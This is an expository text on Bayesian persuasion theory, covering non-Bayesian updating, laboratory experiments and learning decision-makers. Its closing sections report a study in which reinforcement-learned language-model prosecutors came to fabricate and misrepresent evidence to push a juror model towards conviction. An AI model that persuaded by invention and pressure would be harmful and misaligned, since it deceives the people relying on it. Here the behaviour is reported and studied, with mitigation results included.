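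She would not need to know this limit if she convicted with a probability equal to the square of her belief that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor's value function would then be convex, so he would reveal as much as he could. She would always be right if the evidence were unlimited, and would be right about 76% of the time with the limited evidence. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) proves a related result, that a decision-maker with several advisors can induce them all to be truthful and still get her highest possible payoff by committing to a randomised rule.

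A cap on how often the decision-maker takes the advisor's favourite action can have the same effect, as it did for the judge who could convict at most 40 defendants in 100. Su and colleagues give the example of a professor who praises two graduates equally until the hiring department says it can interview only one. Suppose 10 of his 30 students are strong, and the department gains 1 from interviewing a strong student and loses 1 from interviewing a weak one. With no cap, he recommends 20 students, half of them weak, and the department gains nothing. If the department will interview only 10, he recommends the 10 strong ones, and it gains 10.

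This works because the professor, when he has to choose, would rather place a strong student than a weak one. Su and colleagues show that a cap can hurt the decision-maker if the advisor has the opposite preference. They also give an example with three states and three actions where a cap hurts even though the advisor prefers recommendations that fit the facts. Capping the advisor's favourite action leads it to push its second favourite with less clear evidence, and the decision-maker's payoff falls from 3 to about 2.83.

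A decision-maker can benefit from a limit on how many proposals she can accept, even though it may force her to reject a good one. According to *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals*, Raphael Boleslavsky and Christopher Cotton found in 2018 that the backers of two competing proposals disclose more when she can accept only one. In many cases, the better information outweighs the loss of the second proposal.

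Since caps can be so useful, a decision-maker has a reason to invent them. The department might claim to have one interview slot when it has three. Su and colleagues assume the advisor knows the true limit, and leave open what happens when he has to guess whether the limit she states is real.

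## When people and language models do not update by Bayes' rule

Every limit on persuasion so far assumes that the decision-maker uses Bayes' rule. If she weighs evidence wrongly, her beliefs need not average to her prior, and an advisor may be able to persuade her more often than the ceiling of p/t allows. Listening can also leave her worse off on average, which never happens to a Bayesian who knows the error rates.

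### A judge who over-reacts to evidence

Economists often describe such mistakes with a formula that David Grether proposed in 1980. After message m, the decision-maker's probability for state ω is proportional to

π(m | ω)^b × μ₀(ω)^c.

A decision-maker follows Bayes' rule when b, her weight on the evidence, and c, her weight on the base rate, both equal 1. She over-reacts to evidence if b is above 1 and under-reacts if it is below 1. If c is below 1, she neglects the base rate.

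Suppose the judge has b = 2 and c = 1, so she squares every likelihood ratio. She now convicts when a message has a likelihood ratio of at least √(7/3), about 1.53, instead of 7/3. The prosecutor can therefore flag 65% of innocent defendants, up from 43%. The table shows his best test against judges with different values of b.

| weight on evidence (b) | true share of guilty among those convicted | convictions per 100 | judge's average belief in guilt | correct verdicts per 100 |
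|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 43 | 0.21 | 87 |
| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 0.50 | 60 | 0.30 | 70 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 76 | 0.38 | 54 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 83 | 0.41 | 47 |

In every row, the judge assigns guilt a probability of 0.5 after the message "guilty" and 0 after "innocent". At b = 2 she receives "guilty" 76% of the time, so her average belief is 0.38, well above her prior. She would be right more often if she ignored the evidence and acquitted everyone.

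The under-reacting judge is better off than the Bayesian one because the prosecutor has to bring her much stronger evidence, just as if she had committed to convict only when the probability of guilt is at least 0.7.

Neglecting the base rate can increase convictions as much as over-reacting to the evidence does. With b = 1 and c = 0.5, the prosecutor again gets 76 convictions. Even a message that carries no information raises this judge's belief in guilt from 0.3 to about 0.40.

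Beliefs can average to the prior even when the decision-maker breaks Bayes' rule. Suppose a conservative judge moves only halfway from her prior of 0.3 to the correct posterior. The prosecutor needs a correct posterior of 0.7 to bring her to 0.5, so he gets 43 convictions per 100 defendants. The message "innocent" leaves her at 0.15. Her average belief is still exactly 0.3, so checking only the average would not reveal her error.

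### Which updating rules keep the method usable

The concave closure still gives the advisor's best payoff for many of these biases, as de Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, showed. Their condition is that the decision-maker's belief must be a fixed function D of the correct posterior. The function can depend on the prior but not on the signal. The advisor then proceeds as follows:

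1. For each correct posterior ν, find the action the decision-maker takes at her distorted belief D(ν).
2. Average the advisor's payoff from that action over the states, using the correct probabilities in ν.
3. Take the concave closure of the resulting value function and read off its height at the prior.

The correct posteriors must still average to the prior. If D is invertible, applying its inverse to each of her beliefs recovers the correct posteriors, so the results must average to the prior. This is a distorted version of Bayes plausibility.

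An updating rule has such a function D exactly when the decision-maker's response to a message depends only on the message's relative likelihood across the states, and not on its label, how rare it is overall, or which other messages she might have seen. Grether's formula meets this condition, as do conservative updating and several models of wishful thinking. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) calls Grether's formula with c = 1 a "geometric distortion".

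Correlation neglect, which means treating related pieces of evidence as independent, fails the test. Suppose the prosecutor calls two witnesses who both rely on the same laboratory result. If the judge counts them as separate sources, she squares the likelihood ratio and the prosecutor gets 76 convictions. With three such witnesses, he gets 83. De Clippel and Zhang cite a proof by Levy, de Barreda and Razin that an advisor facing this bias can come close to their ideal outcome by adding enough parts to the signal.

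Even when the concave closure works, replacing messages with recommended actions may change what the decision-maker does. Suppose one of three equally likely suspects, A, B and C, is guilty, and a clue clears one of the two innocent ones at random. A judge with b = 2 believes C is guilty with probability 1/2 after either "not A" or "not B". If she detains C only when his guilt is more likely than not, she releases him in both cases. If the advisor instead merges the two clues into a single recommendation to release C, that recommendation is twice as likely when C is guilty as when either of the others is. The judge squares that ratio, so her belief in C's guilt rises to 2/3 and she detains him, whereas a Bayesian would stay at 1/2. De Clippel and Zhang prove that merging messages that lead to the same action always preserves that action only if D maps straight lines to straight lines, which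 Grether's formula does not do with three or more states unless b is 1. The advisor still never needs more messages than there are states.

Which biases suit an advisor depends on the problem. An advisor whose payoff depends only on the action never prefers a more conservative decision-maker to a less conservative one. But de Clippel and Zhang give an example in which an advisor whose payoff also depends on the state prefers the more conservative one. A manager can drop a new venture, give it to Abe or give it to Bob, and success and failure are equally likely. Abe gathers the evidence. He gains 1 if he runs the venture and it succeeds, and loses 2 if he runs it and it fails. The manager prefers Bob once she puts the probability of success above 0.8, because Bob magnifies both gains and losses. If the manager is Bayesian, Abe chooses evidence that leads her to a posterior of either 0 or 0.8,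 and he earns 0.25 on average. If she moves only nine-tenths of the way to the correct posterior, he can give her stronger evidence of success without losing the job to Bob, and he earns 0.3 on average. De Clippel and Zhang also prove that no two different updating rules with invertible distortions can be ranked for all problems.

A bias that works against the advisor can protect the decision-maker, as it did for the under-reacting judge. The buyer in the earlier example purchases only if she expects quality of at least 0.75, and quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If she is Bayesian, the seller recommends the best half of products and she gains nothing on average. If she moves only two-thirds of the way to the correct expectation, he can recommend only the best quarter. By de Clippel and Zhang's formula, this is the amount of conservatism at which she buys exactly the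 products worth buying. If she were more stubborn, she would miss some good products, and if she were stubborn enough, no evidence would persuade her to buy.

Releasing evidence in stages can also matter when the decision-maker does not update by Bayes' rule. The conservative judge still gives a probability of 0.15 to the guilt of each of the 57 defendants whom the first test proved innocent. If she treats that as her new starting point, the prosecutor can win about two more convictions by ordering a second test that always flags the guilty and flags 3% of the innocent. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) finds that the advisor's best payoff from such sequences is typically hard to calculate, even in simple problems where the concave closure solves the one-stage version.

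### When the two sides start from different priors

A Bayesian with a different prior looks biased to an advisor. De Clippel and Zhang show that Alonso and Câmara's model of persuasion with different priors fits their framework. In that model, the decision-maker's posterior for each state is the advisor's posterior multiplied by the ratio of the decision-maker's prior to the advisor's, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

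In the earlier example, the prosecutor puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 and the judge puts it at 0.3. With the usual test, he expects the message "guilty" 71% of the time and she expects it 60% of the time. He expects her belief to rise to about 0.36 on average. She expects his to fall to 0.42 on average, because "guilty" would take it to 0.7 and "innocent" would take it to 0. Each therefore expects honest evidence to bring the other closer to their own view. The predicted conviction rate also depends on whose prior is used. If 40% of defendants are in fact guilty, the judge will convict 66% of all defendants, a rate that neither of them predicted.

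The difference is more serious when one side rules out something the other thinks possible. Galperti (2015) models persuaders who can surprise an audience with evidence it had considered impossible. Bayes' rule is undefined for such evidence because it would require dividing by zero. In Galperti's later version, as de Clippel and Zhang describe it, the audience adopts a new prior that rules nothing out and then updates that prior. An advisor can then change a belief the audience held with certainty, which no evidence could do if the audience were Bayesian.

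### Laboratory tests

People in experiments respond to an advisor's commitment roughly as the theory predicts, but less strongly. The most informative test, reported in *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019), assigned 384 New York University undergraduates to be advisors or decision-makers. An urn held two blue balls and one red one. The decision-maker earned $2 for guessing the colour of the drawn ball, and the advisor earned $2 whenever the guess was red. This is the prosecutor's problem with a 1/3 prior probability of red.

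The advisor first announced a rule for sending messages. The message followed that rule with probability 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the group. Otherwise it was one the advisor had chosen privately after seeing the ball. The advisor could send a false message in half the groups, while in the other half messages were verifiable, so the advisor could stay silent but could not call a blue ball red. Participants played 25 rounds with changing partners, and the analysis uses the last ten.

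Fréchette and colleagues used the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfect Bayesian would have made to measure how much the advisors revealed.

| | 20% commitment | 80% commitment | 100% commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| false messages allowed: theory | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| false messages allowed: observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| messages verifiable: theory | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
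| messages verifiable: observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

As predicted, more commitment made advisors more informative when they could lie and less informative when they couldn't. The advisors also understood what the announcement was for. At 80% commitment with false messages allowed, the announced rules had a correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.02 for the private choices. Decision-makers paid more attention to the announced rule when it was more likely to have produced the message.

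The clearest failure is in the last column. A fully committed advisor should reveal the same amount whether or not messages are verifiable, because the advisor can stay silent instead of sending a false message. But the correlation was more than twice as high when messages were verifiable.

Decision-makers' errors cannot directly explain this gap, since the measure replaces their guesses with those of a Bayesian. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of it to advisors who ignored their power to commit. Such an advisor acts as if he could choose each message after seeing the ball. If he can lie, he always says "red", which tells the decision-maker nothing. If he can't, he reveals every red ball, since the decision-maker would take silence as a sign that the ball isn't red.

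The decision-makers were not Bayesian either. Most guessed red once the evidence passed some threshold, but the threshold differed from person to person. With full commitment and false messages allowed, the correlation between the ball's color and their actual guesses was only 0.22. An advisor who raises the probability of red to just 0.5 therefore can't expect everyone to guess red.

Fréchette and colleagues also describe three simpler experiments. Nguyen (2017) let advisors choose from a short menu of strategies, and a large fraction chose well given how decision-makers responded. In Aristidou and co-authors' experiment (2019), advisors' average strategies were close to equilibrium, and advisors extracted more from decision-makers by choosing information than by offering money. Au and Li (2018) had advisors choose posteriors directly, so nobody needed to apply Bayes' rule, but still found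 inconsistencies with the theory. People seem to do better when the advisor's task is simpler, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in finding a good signal.

Mensch (2025) reports in *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* that evidence from outside the laboratory is sparse. The paper offers a test for data in which the analyst sees the states, the choices and the decision-maker's payoffs, but not the advisor's payoffs. One condition is that each action must be the best one given how often each state occurs when the decision-maker takes it. The judge with b = 2 fails because only 40% of the people she convicts are guilty. The judge with b = 0.5 passes even though she doesn't update by Bayes' rule, because the people she convicts are guilty often enough to justify convicting them. A second condition is that the data fit some advisor who strictly gains from persuasion. Passing both conditions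 would therefore not prove that the decision-maker uses Bayes' rule.

### Decision-makers who learn from experience

Instead of calculating posteriors, a decision-maker may just remember how her past responses to each message turned out. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, study this case over many rounds, with an advisor that makes no commitment and can change its signal at any time.

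The results depend on how well the decision-maker learns. Her regret is how much more she would have earned by always answering each message with the one response that turned out best. Swap regret is a stricter standard because it also counts what she would have gained by replacing one action with another every time she took it, such as giving a heavy sentence whenever she gave a light one.

- If her average regret per round is r, the advisor can get at least its classic payoff under commitment, minus an amount on the order of √r. It can do so by repeating one fixed signal.
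- If her average swap regret is r, the advisor can get at most the classic payoff plus an amount on the order of r, even if it knows her learning method and keeps changing its signal.
- If she has low regret but not low swap regret, the advisor can sometimes do much better than the classic payoff.

So an average swap regret of 0.01 might lower the advisor's average payoff by about 0.1 or raise it by about 0.01, up to constants that depend on the problem. The loss can be larger than the gain because a decision-maker who loses 0.01 per round on average may be losing 0.1 by mistake in a tenth of the rounds, and in each of those rounds the advisor may lose everything it hoped to gain.

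The third result needs more than two actions. With two, always acquitting differs from what the judge did only in the cases where she convicted, so low regret already implies low swap regret. Suppose the prosecutor reveals the truth in 100 cases to build trust, then says "guilty" every time. A judge who convicts as long as at least half of the defendants called guilty so far were in fact guilty will keep convicting for 75 more cases. By then she has convicted 105 of 175 defendants, exactly 60%.

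A decision-maker with low swap regret is almost as well protected as one who follows Bayes' rule, and an advisor who interacts with her repeatedly has almost as much power as one who can commit. Both results require the decision-maker to find out how her choices turned out. A judge who never finds out whether the people she convicted were guilty can't learn this way.

### Language models as advisors and audiences

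Researchers have started to use language models as both advisor and decision-maker. In *Efficient Model-agnostic Alignment via Bayesian Persuasion*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to pick out useful hints for larger ones from seven pieces of information about each problem, which stressed different aspects of the solution. With GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, as the advisor, the larger models improved by an average of 16.1% in mathematics and 13.7% in writing code. The advisor and the larger models had the same goal, and the reported gains measure only task performance, so they don't show how the larger models updated their beliefs.

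In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave language models opposed interests and let them communicate in ordinary language. For example, one model wrote recommendation letters for students and another decided whom to hire. Each strategy was a set of instructions to a model. A program repeatedly computed an equilibrium among the instructions found so far, then searched for better instructions for each side. Li and colleagues report that the method reproduced the theory's results in classic problems and found effective strategies in more complex ones. This is weak evidence about how models behave by default, because the program was searching for an equilibrium and the set-up included commitment and obedience.

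*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) assumes that a realistic audience will make mistakes, and uses de Clippel and Zhang's distorted updating rules to help language models imitate people. No single distortion suits every persuasion problem, so a model that imitates people well in one setting may need a different rule in another.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) simulated a courtroom using 1,221 criminal trials from London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A language model acted as prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence for each case. A larger model acted as juror and reported its probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the prosecutor for raising that probability, and nothing in the training favoured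 honest persuasion.

With a juror whose starting belief was 0.1, 100 training steps had these effects on the two main prosecutor models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B:

| | before training | after training |
|---|---|---|
| average rise in the juror's belief, Qwen3-4B | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| average rise in the juror's belief, Qwen3-8B | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| fabricated claims per trial | about 1 | more than 6 |

The prosecutors also misrepresented real evidence more often and pressed the juror more directly to change its belief. They also fabricated more in two settings where they had not trained, selling houses and nutrition. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from dishonest ones.

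Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate. When Wei and colleagues asked the prosecutors whether their invented claims were true, the models from later in training accepted more of them. Training the models to recognise fabrications made them almost perfect at it, but they still used about as many dishonest strategies as before. Penalising each dishonest strategy worked better. After 200 steps with the penalty, the number per trial fell by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger, but their persuasiveness also improved much less.

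The juror's average belief rose from 0.1 to about 0.96. A Bayesian who expected the prosecutor to make such arguments regardless of the truth would hardly have changed their belief. But the experiment is an imperfect test of Bayes plausibility, because the juror had no information about the rule the prosecutor followed, and its starting belief of 0.1 may not have matched the strength of the evidence in these cases. The same model also served as both the juror and the judge of which claims were fabricated, so anything it tends to miss could affect both measurements.

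### What selective information leaves out

These results support a common objection to the theory, that AI systems do not persuade people mainly by choosing which true findings to reveal. An AI can also invent evidence, win a user's trust over months of conversation, or decide what the user thinks about. Nor does a user know a chatbot's error rates. On this view, a ceiling such as p/t is falsely reassuring because the theory leaves out the methods that matter most.

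The theory can answer parts of the objection. Models of cheap talk and partial commitment allow for false reports, and the alignment probability α measures how much trust the advisor deserves. Attention is harder to include. De Clippel and Zhang cite a model by Bloedel and Segal in which a decision-maker chooses how attentive to be. Her belief after a message then depends on her stakes and on all the messages she might have received, so no fixed distortion describes it.

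The more general reply is that the theory isolates what selective information can do by itself. When the over-reacting judge convicts 76 defendants, the prosecutor could have won 60 of those convictions from a perfect reasoner, and the judge's mistake accounts for the other 16. This seems a good reason to use the model for analysis, but it doesn't make 60% a safe upper limit on convictions with a real audience.

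We can't tell from measured changes of opinion how much AI persuasion depends on faulty updating. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Salvi and co-authors in which language models changed people's beliefs more often than human opponents did in one-on-one debates. Some of those people may have learned something true and relevant, in which case a Bayesian would have changed her mind too. Bayes plausibility restricts only her average belief across everything she might have heard, so it allows a large change after one conversation, or even the same change in everyone who hears the same good argument.

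A better test would randomly assign an AI to argue for or against each of many claims, and tell the audience which side it was on and how it chose its evidence. The assigned side would carry no information about whether the claim was true. If beliefs still moved towards the AI's side on average, whichever side that was, the audience would be failing to discount for the AI's selection of evidence. The experimenter would also have to compare each belief with the correct posterior, because an audience that updates too little, like the judge who moves only halfway, would also show no average shift.
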